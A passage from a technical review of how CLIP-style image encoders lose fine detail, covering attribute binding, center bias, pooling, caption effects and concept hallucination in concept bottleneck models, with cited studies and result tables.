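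*Readout Blindness* (2026) reports a similar gap for left and right. CLIP's score chose the correct direction 49.6% of the time, about chance, while another method of reading the same unchanged encoders reached 90%. That method reached only 41% on a harder test with four options, so the information is not always easy to recover.

Most explanation methods built on CLIP use its ordinary similarity score rather than a retrained comparison, so they can't detect an attribute that doesn't affect the score, even if the embedding contains it.

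### Identifying a class from its description

If CLIP's score reflected attributes well, a good description of a bird should be enough to find its species. Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, tested this on six datasets. They had a language model describe each class, replaced the class name with a general word such as "bird", and classified photos by the descriptions alone. Some descriptions were free-form sentences about the whole object. Others were short phrases about one part each, much like the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. These are the results for ViT-L/14:

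| Dataset | Class name only | Name and free-form description | Free-form description only | Short part phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 62.6% | 64.0% | 19.8% | 3.6% |
| Cars | 72.1% | 74.3% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| Dogs | 65.6% | 72.6% | 26.5% | 5.5% |
| Flowers | 72.3% | 74.0% | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| Pets | 87.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 17.1% |
| Food | 78.7% | 85.4% | 65.0% | 40.4% |

With short phrases, accuracy on the 200 bird species fell from 62.6% to 3.6%, while guessing would give 0.5%. Accuracy on food fell least, possibly because a description of a dish can name its ingredients, which are themselves objects.

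Adding a description to the class name improved results by one to seven points. This gain may not mean that CLIP uses the description, because in WaffleCLIP, an earlier study that Baron and colleagues cite, random words next to the class name worked about as well.

The drop without names may also occur because the descriptions fit several species. Many sparrows are small, brown and streaked, so a person with only the written description might not find the right species either. Baron and colleagues avoid this problem in another test by covering one attribute at a time. GPT-4 listed the attributes of each bird species and wrote five false variants of each attribute. CLIP then had to choose between, for example, "A bird with red wings" and versions with green wings, purple wings and so on. It chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

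On color questions, CLIP did best on the body, at 50%, and reached 33% on the head. The body is also the largest part, which probably helps. CLIP did worse on shape, averaging 23% and scoring only 2% on head shape. A score that far below guessing means that CLIP consistently scored a wrong phrase above the right one. Some phrases may score high for most birds, whatever the photo shows.

GPT-4-vision, a multimodal language model, scored between 72% and 81% on the three attribute types, so most of the answers seem to be visible in the photos. However, the answer key came from GPT-4's knowledge of the species, so GPT-4-vision could sometimes match it by recognizing the bird and recalling what it usually looks like.

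### A bird with blue wheels

Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, confirmed the gap that Baron and colleagues had found. Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, accuracy averaged 78.2% with class names and 24.3% with descriptions alone. They then joined each class name to a description, either one of its own or one from a different class, as in "a bird with blue wheels". A prediction counted as correct only if the top-scoring prompt had both the right class name and a right description. Accuracy averaged 2.3%, with 5% on a dataset of pets and 1% on one of cars.

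A prompt with the right car and the wrong description counts as an error under this rule, so this result does not mean that CLIP stopped recognizing cars. Guessing would also score far lower than with class names alone, because there are many more prompts to choose from.

Xue and colleagues measured how much CLIP's score changes when the description is wrong and when the class name is wrong. The score appears to be the cosine similarity multiplied by 100. Averaged over six datasets, a description from another class lowered the score by 0.23, and a wrong class name lowered it by 5.91.

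Suppose that a photo of a bird scores 25.0 with "a bird with a red beak". Going by these averages, the other prompts would score as follows:

| Prompt | Score | Share of probability |
|---|---|---|
| "a bird with a red beak" | 25.0 | 56% |
| "a bird with blue wheels" | 24.8 | 44% |
| "a car with a red beak" | 19.1 | 0.2% |

The last column applies CLIP's softmax at the temperature cap from training. The third score is a rough estimate, because Xue and colleagues measured the effect of the class name without descriptions. Adding wheels to the prompt barely changes its score, even though the photo shows none, while changing "bird" to "car" brings its probability close to zero. When the true and false descriptions score this closely, small effects of wording can determine which one scores higher.

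The average difference of 0.23 between matching and mismatched descriptions probably understates how CLIP responds to a false description. In a dataset of flowers, a description from another class often fits anyway, since many species have yellow petals, and the mismatched descriptions scored 0.10 higher than the matching ones. In Caltech, a dataset of very different objects, a description from another class is more likely to be false. Matching descriptions scored 0.79 higher there, but a wrong class name made a difference of 9.04.

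### Different photos with nearly the same embedding

In an older test, *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large collections for pairs of photos that look clearly different but that CLIP's ViT-L/14 encodes almost identically, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. To find visible differences automatically, they required a similarity below 0.6 in DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text. They then wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly.

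The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has a version for CLIP-style models called MMVP-VLM, with 15 pairs of photos for each of nine kinds of difference. A model gets credit for a pair only if it matches both photos to their captions, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Tong and colleagues tested the first four encoders below, and *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) added SigLIP 2.

| Encoder | Color and appearance | Structure | Presence of a feature | Orientation | All nine kinds |
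|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 53.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 19.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 20.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | 66.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H/14, 224 pixels | 66.7% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 39.3% |
| SigLIP 2, 224 pixels | 80.0% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 35.6% |

Raising the input from 224 to 336 pixels more than doubles the number of patches but hardly changed CLIP's overall score, so a shortage of patches isn't the main cause of these errors. The newer encoders do about twice as well overall. SigLIP 2 gets 12 of the 15 color pairs right but only 2 of the 15 orientation pairs.

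The comparison somewhat favors the newer encoders. *un²CLIP* (2025) notes that Tong and colleagues chose the pairs adversarially, selecting images that the original CLIP embeds close together. CLIP's low score is partly due to that choice, and other encoders may have scored lower on different pairs.

The benchmark is also small, so one pair moves the score for a single kind of difference by 6.7 points. With 135 pairs in all, an overall score near 38% has a margin of error of about eight points, which makes the ranking of SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and DFN uncertain. Retraining adds more variation. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one method for improving CLIP three times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Even so, no encoder comes close to the human result on the questions. The best of the specially retrained encoders in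 *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reached 43.0%.

The embeddings of two photos can be up to 18 degrees apart and still have a similarity above 0.95. A trained comparison like the one Bianchi and colleagues used might detect the difference between the photos from that gap, so such a high similarity doesn't prove that the difference is missing from the embeddings.

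### Recognizing the class without its attributes

In Baron and colleagues' tests, CLIP picked the right bird species out of 200 about 63% of the time, but the right head color out of six only 33% of the time. Most of its correct species answers can't have come from scores for the birds' attributes. A person who identifies a red-headed woodpecker can usually point to the red head as a reason, but a correct species from CLIP doesn't show that the attributes listed beside it are correct too.

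A concept bottleneck model can classify birds well even if its concept scores are poor measures of the concepts. Its final layer only needs the scores to differ consistently between species. If "a red head" scores high for a woodpecker species because of its outline or its black and white wings, the layer can use that score just as well. The model then gives the right species and lists "a red head" as the main reason, although the color of the head had little effect on the prediction.

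An explanation based on CLIP scores can also miss a detail that the classifier uses. Bianchi and colleagues showed that CLIP's embeddings contain information about color that has little effect on the ordinary score. A classifier trained directly on the embeddings could therefore rely on the red of the head, while the explanation leaves it out.

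## Where between the pixels and the score is the detail lost?

A woodpecker's red head can be lost at several points between the photo and the score. Resizing may blur it. The image encoder's first layer may mix it with background in the same patch, and pooling may leave it out of the image embedding. Even if the embedding contains it, the cosine similarity may give it almost no weight. The training captions determine which details the encoders learn to keep.

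Where a detail is lost determines whether it can be recovered. No method can recover color that resizing has removed, but if the color is still in the patch tokens or the image embedding, a better readout (another way of extracting information from the same encoder) could recover it.

### Resizing and patches

If low resolution caused most of CLIP's errors, larger inputs should correct many of them. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 224 and 336 pixels on benchmarks that test how objects, attributes and positions combine. The larger input raised accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. Chew and colleagues made the same change to two other encoders and measured how well they recognized objects away from the center of a photo. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 67.1% for one and fell from 35.1% to 33.5% for the other.

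Smaller patches don't reliably help either. ViT-B/16 did better than ViT-B/32 on only four of the eight benchmarks in *Is CLIP ideal?* and worse on the other four.

None of these benchmarks targets tiny objects, so they can't show that resizing and patching preserve detail in general. Chew and colleagues also built an artificial test called GRID, in which they pasted small pictures of clothes, food, animals and vehicles onto textured backgrounds. When the pasted picture was the size of one patch, about 2% of the image, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 named it correctly only 19% of the time, even in the center, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. Accuracy rose with object size in the two encoders for which they plotted it. But the test has no human baseline, and a plate of food shrunk to 32 pixels may be hard for anyone to name.

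Cropping can remove an object near the edge altogether. Chew and colleagues ruled this out for their main test by checking every photo after preprocessing.

### Pooling and the center of the image

If the patch tokens contain a detail that the image embedding lacks, the detail was lost in pooling. Chew and colleagues argue that this happens to objects away from the center of the image, an effect they call center bias.

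The test used 418 photos from What'sUp, a dataset in which a household object is on, under, to the left or to the right of a table or chair. The encoder chose among four descriptions of each photo: the object, the furniture, both (the correct answer), or something else. The 105 photos with the object on the furniture formed the center group, because the object in them is usually near the middle of the photo. The other 313 formed the off-center group.

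All 17 encoders did worse on the off-center group, by 17.5 to 56 points. Chew and colleagues then tried two remedies that need no retraining, and the last two columns of the table give the off-center accuracy with each.

| Encoder | Center | Off-center | Off-center, red boxes | Off-center, changed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 21.8% | 49.2% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
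| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 23.3% | 25.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% | 56.5% | 48.9% |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 89.5% | 33.5% | 73.5% | not tested |
| SigLIP, 512 pixels | 97.1% | 69.6% | 70.9% | not tested |

OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 scored 10.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it consistently scored a wrong answer highest. For a photo of a pot beside a chair, CLIP favored "a chair", which is incomplete but not false. Such an error shows that the chair dominates the score, but the embedding may still contain information about the pot.

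Chew and colleagues examined the embedding with SpLiCE, which rebuilds an image embedding out of words. For a photo of a toy dog in the middle of a table, the words with the highest weights were "table" (0.121), "desk" (0.035) and "dog" (0.034). When the dog was at the edge, "table" rose to 0.145 and "dog" disappeared from the top words, which now included "finished" and "woodworking". A weak trace of the dog could remain in the embedding, as with any word missing from a SpLiCE list.

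In Chew and colleagues' example, attention maps from the last layer show the class token attending mostly to the table, while some patch tokens attend to a bottle and a wall socket. This is consistent with detail being lost at pooling, but the evidence is indirect, because an attention map shows where a token takes information from, not what information it holds.

Changing the attention is a more direct test. Let $a_j$ be the share of its attention that the class token gives to patch j in the last layer, and $a_0$ the share it gives to itself. Chew and colleagues set the class token's own share to zero and scaled up the others so that they again add up to 1:

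$$a_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{a_j}{1-a_0}$$

Off-center accuracy rose by 17.3 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 14.7 for OpenCLIP's, so the patch tokens must have held usable information that pooling left out. The two larger encoders gained only 0.6 and 2.9 points. The method also requires a class token, which SigLIP lacks.

The formula leaves the ratio between any two patches unchanged, so central patches keep any advantage they had over those at the edge. The gain must come from relying less on what the class token had gathered in earlier layers. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, accuracy on the center group also rose, from 62.9% to 76.2%, and the gap between the center and off-center groups narrowed by only four points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that pooling loses information than that it loses information from the edges in particular.

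The other remedy uses a separate object detector to find the objects and draws red boxes around them. In the example of the dog at the edge, the red box brought "pets" and "dog" back into the SpLiCE list. Off-center accuracy rose by 7.7 points on average and by 40 for one EVA02 encoder. But it fell by 10.1 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, by 8.5 for NegCLIP (a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions with swapped words) and slightly for CoCa and ViTamin-L. It didn't change for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Accuracy on the center group fell for 14 of the 17 encoders. Where the boxes help, part of the reason could be that two boxes make a description with two objects fit better.

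### How much of the gap comes from position?

The What'sUp photos differ in more than the object's position. An object under a table is more likely to be in shadow or partly hidden than one on top of it. Chew and colleagues defend their split by measuring the average distance from each object to the center of the photo, as a share of the photo's diagonal. It was 0.06 for objects on the furniture, 0.19 for those under it, 0.27 for those to the left and 0.26 for those to the right.

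They also repeated the test without the "under" photos and found similar gaps. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, off-center accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.4%. If the three off-center positions have about equal numbers of photos, this encoder was right for about 69% of the objects under furniture and 80% of those beside it. The objects underneath are closer to the center, so distance from the center can't be the only cause of the errors. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 had the opposite pattern, with about 54% accuracy for objects under furniture and 42% for those beside it.

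GRID removes these differences by placing the same small picture once in the central cell of a 7 × 7 grid and once in the outer ring. For objects one patch in size, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 was right 17.2% of the time in the center and 15.1% in the outer ring, a gap of 2 points compared with 55 on What'sUp. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had the largest gap of the four encoders, at 4.5 points. Accuracy this close to guessing leaves little room for a gap, but Chew and colleagues also found a gap with larger objects.

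GRID also differs from What'sUp in that its images contain only one object and a texture. In What'sUp, a much larger piece of furniture competes with the object for the class token's attention. Much of the gap in What'sUp may come from this competition, and relatively little from position itself. That would match the preference for large objects that Abbasi and colleagues found. On GRID, the red boxes lowered average accuracy for both positions, and the changed attention raised it by only about half a point.

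Li and colleagues tested pooling differently, by training two versions of LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model that takes its image input from CLIP's frozen ViT-L/14. One version received all 576 patch tokens, as LLaVA-1.5 normally does, and the other received only the class token. They tested both on pairs of What'sUp photos that differ only in the position of an object, and counted a pair as correct if the model matched both photos to the right descriptions. On the left-or-right pairs in one half of the dataset, the version with patch tokens got 68.9% right and the version with only the class token got 8.7%, where guessing would give 25%.

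This suggests that pooling discards much of the information about position, or stores it in a form that the language model couldn't learn to use. Chew and colleagues report that averaging the patch tokens instead fails for plain CLIP, because its final projection was trained only on the class token.

### Captions that leave most of the image out

Pooling must discard some information, and training determines which. If the captions cause the loss of detail, changing only the captions should change which details the encoder keeps.

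*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) explains why CLIP's image encoder would favor prominent objects. The encoder has to produce its embedding without access to the caption, and a photo contains far more than its caption mentions. Captions usually mention the most prominent object, so the encoder does best by representing that.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose an image embedding has length 1, with one component b for "woodpecker" and another, c, for "red head", at right angles. A caption that mentions only the bird has the embedding (1, 0), and one that mentions both has (1, 1)/√2. If a fraction p of the captions mention the head, the average similarity is

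$$(1-p)\,b + p\,\frac{b+c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{which is highest when} \qquad \frac{c}{b} = \frac{p}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)+p}$$

When every caption mentions the head, the head's component should be as large as the bird's. It should be 41% as large when half the captions mention the head, and under 4% as large when one in twenty do. When no caption mentions the head, any component for it lowers the similarity. This calculation leaves out the other part of the loss, which trains the encoder to tell similar photos apart. So the embedding can contain a rarely mentioned detail as a component so small that it barely affects the cosine similarity, though a trained readout might still detect it.

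Schrodi and colleagues tested the explanation on images of digits that varied in color, size, thickness and other attributes. They measured object bias by how much more alike two embeddings are when the images share an object than when they share an attribute:

$$\text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{s}^{\,\text{same}}_{\text{object}} - \bar{s}^{\,\text{different}}_{\text{object}}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{s}^{\,\text{same}}_{\text{attribute}} - \bar{s}^{\,\text{different}}_{\text{attribute}}\right)$$

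Here $\bar{s}$ is an average similarity. When the captions mentioned more attributes and the images stayed the same, the bias toward the digit fell and accuracy rose. In another experiment, every caption mentioned one chosen factor, such as color or thickness, and the resulting model was biased toward that factor. The bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention a thing when the image shows it. Overall word frequency doesn't explain the bias, since attribute words are more common than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a large web dataset.

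The evidence from real photos is weaker. Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models on 12 million web images, using either full captions or captions with half or three quarters of the text removed. Training on full captions gave better retrieval than training on half captions and brought image and text embeddings closer together. But across 98 existing models, they found no clear relation between object bias and accuracy on attributes. Models that recognized objects better usually recognized attributes better too, so a lower object bias alone doesn't guarantee better attribute scores.

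Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, applied the same approach to binding, the ability to register which attribute belongs to which object. They trained small CLIP models from scratch on images of two digits. They then tested whether each model could tell the true caption from one that swapped an attribute between the digits, counting only attributes the model had recognized on both digits.

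With captions modeled on 100 real web images, the largest models scored between 50% and 74% on the six attributes, where guessing would give 50%. With ideal captions, which always described both digits and gave about 3.5 attributes for each, models of the same size scored between 98% and 100%. Both sets of models had the same architecture, including the pooling and the cosine similarity, so the architecture can't have prevented binding in these images. This may not hold for photos with dozens of objects.

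One harmful property was a "salient" object, which captions always mention first. Gurung and colleagues modeled it as an object in the center of the image. Binding became very poor when more than 75% of the images had a salient object, and over 90% of the real images they labeled had at least one. Training on photos with a central subject could also produce the center bias that Chew and colleagues measured, though neither study tested this.

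Longer captions don't automatically solve the problem. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) point out that long captions, whether written by people or language models, usually begin with a one-sentence summary of the image. An encoder can match most images from that sentence alone, so training does little to make it use the details that follow. The researchers tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on such captions, by using detailed descriptions to search for photos. Deleting the first sentence lowered accuracy by 17.1 points, though some of that drop is unavoidable because the sentence contains information. Swapping the first and fourth sentences, which removes no information, still lowered accuracy by 9.7 points.

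Lavoie and colleagues then trained with an additional caption that left out the summary. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.9% on the same photos and from 82.7% to 92.6% on a set of city scenes. This result may help explain why Long-CLIP did no better than guessing on the hardest captions in the benchmark by Bianchi and colleagues, even though it was trained on long captions.

### What the cosine similarity ignores

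If the detail is lost when CLIP compares the image and text embeddings, a trained classifier should still be able to read it from the image embedding. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this for binding, meaning which attribute belongs to which object, in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on frozen embeddings. Each probe predicted the color or material of one kind of object, such as the cube, in a computer-generated scene with two objects. The test scenes contained combinations of object and attribute that were absent from the probe's training data.

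They also gave CLIP two captions for each scene, one correct and one with the attributes swapped. Finally, they multiplied the text embeddings by a trained matrix and repeated the comparison.

| Scenes | Probe on the image embedding | CLIP score, two captions | CLIP score with trained matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 96% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions mixed) | 95% | 50% | 94% |

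The probes chose among four or eight attributes, so random guessing would score 25% or 12%. A fairer baseline is higher, because a probe that detected both colors but couldn't tell which object had which would still be right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder to register attributes without linking them to objects, and a probe on its image embeddings reached 66%. CLIP's results are well above that, so its image embedding contains information about which attribute belongs to which object, but the ordinary score doesn't use it.

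The information becomes harder to recover as the number of objects grows. On CLEVR, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Probes on the text embeddings stayed above 80%, which suggests that the image encoder loses information that adjusting the text cannot restore. In another test, however, a classifier could tell whether one red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes more than 80% of the time, with up to 35 objects in the image, while CLIP's own score was at chance.

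The gains on real photos were smaller. After training on COCO, the matrix raised accuracy from 63% to 69% on a test of attributes and from 62% to 74% on a test with swapped words. Retraining both encoders, as in NegCLIP, gave 71% and 75%. Either the remaining errors have another cause, or this kind of training doesn't fix them.

Li and colleagues compared CLIP with multimodal language models that use the same frozen image encoder. To score a description, they asked the language model whether the image showed it and took the probability of "Yes". On the left-or-right pairs from What'sUp, CLIP got 1.9% right and the released LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%. On MMVP-VLM, the benchmark of visually different photos with similar embeddings, CLIP got 20.7% and LLaVA-1.5 got 49.6%. A language model can't solve these pairs from the wording alone, because both photos come with the same two descriptions. The information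 must come from CLIP's image encoder, and LLaVA extracts much more of it than CLIP does.

LLaVA also had different training data and a much larger language model, so Li and colleagues tested these separately. After fine-tuning on LLaVA's data, CLIP still scored 1.9% on the left-or-right test. Adding patch tokens and information about their order raised the score to 22.3%, which is below chance. Replacing the text encoder with a stronger one lowered it to 10.7%.

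They then turned LLaVA itself into an encoder that embeds images and texts separately and compares the embeddings by cosine similarity. It got 95.1% of the pairs right when its prompt for the image included the question, and none when the prompt left the question out. CLIP's difficulty therefore comes from computing one image embedding for all purposes, before it receives any phrase, rather than from cosine similarity itself. A concept bottleneck model has the same limitation because it compares the same image embedding with every concept on its list, such as "a red head" or "a curved beak".

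### Does geometry rule out a repair?

*Is CLIP ideal?* makes the stronger claim that no amount of training could fix the image embedding. It argues that if a CLIP-like space represents which objects are in an image, it can't also represent which attribute belongs to which object. Two different scenes would then have the same embedding, and no readout could tell the scenes apart.

The argument starts with an image of two objects, x and y. Its embedding i(x, y) should be similar to the embeddings of each object alone and dissimilar to those of all other objects. The vector that achieves this best points in the direction of their sum:

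$$i(x,y) = \frac{i(x)+i(y)}{\|i(x)+i(y)\|}$$

Next, giving object x an attribute a should move its embedding only slightly, toward the embedding t(a) of the attribute's name:

$$i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,i(x) + p\,t(a)$$

Here δ is small, and p is the same for both objects if the attribute suits them equally well. Attribute b has a weight q in the same way. Adding the two objects then gives

$$i(x_a,y_b) \propto (1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b) \propto i(x_b,y_a)$$

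A red cube with a blue sphere would have exactly the same embedding as a blue cube with a red sphere.

The first step assumes more than recognizing the objects requires. The image only has to score higher with "cube" and "sphere" than with absent objects, and many vectors near the sum satisfy this. The derivation also assumes that the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out, whereas real image embeddings cluster in one region. Dropping that assumption adds the same term to both scenes, so they remain identical.

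The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that "red" shifts every object in the same way. Suppose that the encoder also adds a small vector $r_{xa}$ for each combination of object and attribute, at right angles to everything else. The two scenes then differ by approximately

$$r_{xa} + r_{yb} - r_{xb} - r_{ya}$$

This difference isn't zero, and if the added vectors are small enough, the rankings of objects and attributes don't change. A trained readout can amplify a difference that appears consistently whenever a cube is red. *Is CLIP ideal?* argues that its result still holds under random noise, but a consistent difference like this isn't random.

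The experiments also contradict the claim for color. If the claim were true, re-projecting CLIP's embeddings could not help, but Koishigarina and colleagues re-projected them with a matrix and raised accuracy on CLEVR from 58% to 95%. Gurung and colleagues trained models on ideal captions, and those models bind attributes almost perfectly with ordinary cosine similarity.

The evidence on position is more favorable to the claim. *Is CLIP ideal?* reports that a small network trained to score pairs of image and text embeddings stayed at chance on What'sUp. LLaVA also failed when given only the class token. Two different failed readouts are stronger evidence than one that the information is absent, but they don't prove it.

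*Is CLIP ideal?* proposes a repair that computes the similarity of every word fragment with every patch token and trains a small network to score the resulting map. Accuracy on What'sUp rose from 30.5% to 63.7%, but on a dataset of flowers it fell from 67.7% to 43.7%, so this readout recovers position but is worse at recognizing species.

Most of these successful readouts recovered the color or position of objects that were easy to see. The closest evidence for small objects comes from Abbasi and colleagues, whose trained classifiers identified the small object much less reliably than the large one. The last column of the table is therefore less certain for a woodpecker's head than for a cube.

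| Point of loss | Main evidence | Could a better readout recover the detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing and cropping | Larger inputs help little on ordinary benchmarks; objects one patch in size are hard to recognize even in the center | No, the encoder never receives the missing pixels |
| Patches | Smaller patches give no consistent gain; tests rarely isolate this step for tiny objects | Only if the patch tokens still contain the detail |
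| Pooling | Chew and colleagues improved two smaller encoders by changing the attention; LLaVA fails on position with only the class token | Often, by using the patch tokens; less reliably from the image embedding |
| Training captions | Schrodi and colleagues and Gurung and colleagues changed only the data and the models kept different details | Only if the encoder kept the detail at a small scale; otherwise it needs retraining |
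| Cosine comparison | Koishigarina and colleagues read binding from embeddings whose CLIP score was near chance | Yes, for color in simple scenes; partly in crowded scenes and real photos |

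## Does a high CLIP score mean that the concept is in the image?

CLIP can score any phrase against any image, even if the phrase describes something an image can't show. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found "loud, rasping voice" in the concept lists of two published models for recognizing birds, as they report in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* A photo can't show a voice, so a high score for this phrase must come from something else, such as the appearance of a noisy species.

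The same can happen with a visible concept. A photo of a red-headed woodpecker may score high for "a red head" even when a branch hides the head. In a 2025 study of concept localization, Kazmierczak and colleagues call this concept hallucination, meaning an error about whether a concept is present, typically because it was inferred from context or the object's class. Of the 29 concept-based models they list, 28 rely on CLIP.

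### The same class with and without the part

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested CLIP for hallucination by choosing a class, a part typical of it, and a second class that lacks the part. In one example from CUB, the bird dataset, these were the red-headed woodpecker, "long pointed beak" and the bay-breasted warbler. They compared CLIP's average score for the phrase on photos of the woodpecker with its beak visible, photos of the woodpecker without a visible beak, and photos of the warbler. They repeated each comparison ten times with newly drawn photos. They used ten combinations from CUB, ten from ImageNet and nine from MonumAI, a dataset of 908 photos of monuments in four architectural styles.

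| Dataset | Class with part visible | Same class, part absent | Other class, part absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 ± 1.74 | 15.61 ± 1.65 | 12.73 ± 2.06 | 0.50 |
| MonumAI | 18.16 ± 2.45 | 18.09 ± 2.38 | 16.71 ± 2.75 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 ± 1.93 | 19.18 ± 1.37 | 14.82 ± 1.80 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the photos without the part had a higher average score than the photos with it. A rate of 0.50 is no better than chance. Averaging over a set cancels much of the random variation between photos, so if visible parts raised the score even slightly, the rate should have been well below 0.50. The rates of 0.40 are a little better, but with only nine or ten combinations per dataset, the difference from 0.50 could be due to chance.

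The gaps between the averages are easier to compare in units of the spread. For two sets of photos with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and spreads $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standardized gap is

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}}$$

On CUB, the gap between visible and absent parts is (15.58 − 15.61)/1.70, or −0.02. In photos without the part, the gap between the two species is (15.61 − 12.73)/1.87, or 1.54.

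| Dataset | Part visible or absent, same class | One class or the other, part absent from both |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | −0.02 | 1.54 |
| MonumAI | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet | 0.10 | 2.73 |

If the scores are normally distributed, a bird photo with the part outscores a photo of the same species without it about 50% of the time. A photo of the typical species outscores a photo of the other species about 86% of the time, although neither photo shows the part. The score therefore provides a lot of information about the species but almost none about whether the part is visible.

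The size of the class gap depends on the classes. Some ImageNet combinations are very easy to separate, such as a computer keyboard and a convertible for the concept "key". The MonumAI classes are styles that look more alike, such as baroque and renaissance, but the class gap is still about 18 times the gap between visible and absent parts.

Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the photos without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to score higher. A photo without a bird's long tail, for example, often shows its head and breast up close. The bird's larger size in the frame could raise the score by about as much as the missing tail lowers it, so CLIP may respond to the tail more than the averages suggest.

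The labels on CUB are also doubtful because they come from Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for a phrase. In one combination, the part is the "brown or grayish body" of a whip-poor-will. Almost any photo of a bird shows its body, so the detector probably missed it in many of the "absent" photos. However, if a fraction e of the labels in each set is wrong, the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the true one, so 20% errors would leave 60% of the gap. Moderate label errors therefore can't explain why the gap on CUB is close to zero. The gaps are also tiny on the other two datasets, which don't use the detector's labels.

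### Removing context from the score

To reduce hallucination, Kazmierczak and colleagues propose CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability). It starts from the exact sum that splits a CLIP score by layer, patch and attention head. Heads are attention steps that run in parallel within a layer, and each head's contributions form a small heatmap over the patches. CHILI is designed to keep the heads that respond to the named part and discard those that respond to its surroundings.

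It first smooths each head's map by replacing every cell with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it. This removes isolated spikes, which often come from patches where a vision transformer stores information about the whole image. CHILI then gives each head a weight, using training photos in which the outline or box of the part is known:

$$w = \text{average of } \left(1 - e^{-\alpha\,\text{IoU}}\right)$$

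Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two areas match. Here it is the area shared by the part and the above-average cells of the head's map, divided by the total area they cover together. The constant α controls how quickly the weight w grows with IoU. If α were 5, a head with an IoU of 0.5 would get a weight of 0.92, and one with an IoU of 0.05 a weight of 0.22. CHILI multiplies each smoothed map by its head's weight and adds up all the cells to get the "object" score. The remaining share of each map, 1 − w, goes into a "context" score.

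The separation is only approximate. The weights are the same for every photo, so a head that usually highlights the right part keeps its full weight even in photos where it highlights something else. Small parts also have little influence on the weights. If a fifth of a map's cells are above average and the part covers 1% of the image, the IoU can't exceed 0.05, even if those cells cover the whole part.

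Kazmierczak and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a photo with the part scores higher than a photo of the same class without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also built a concept bottleneck model (CBM) on each score and compared how well the models classified the photos.

| Dataset | Detection AUC, full score | Detection AUC, CHILI | Class accuracy, full score | Class accuracy, CHILI |
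|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.05% | 64.90% |
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.67% | 74.34% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.55% | 72.80% |

Detection improved on all three datasets but stayed poor. Even on ImageNet, the photo without the part scored higher in about 40% of pairs. On CUB, an earlier correction method called locate-then-correct did about as well, at 0.532.

Classification accuracy fell by less than one point. Kazmierczak and colleagues infer from the especially small loss on CUB that the classifier there depends mainly on the bird and not on its surroundings. This may be right, but a score can respond to the bird without responding to the named part, and an AUC of 0.533 suggests that CHILI's score still mostly reflects the whole bird.

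### CLIP as a substitute for human labels

*Concept hallucination* matters most when CLIP's scores replace human labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three substitutes for human labels: comparing image and text embeddings, searching the image with an object detector, and asking a multimodal language model whether the concept is present.

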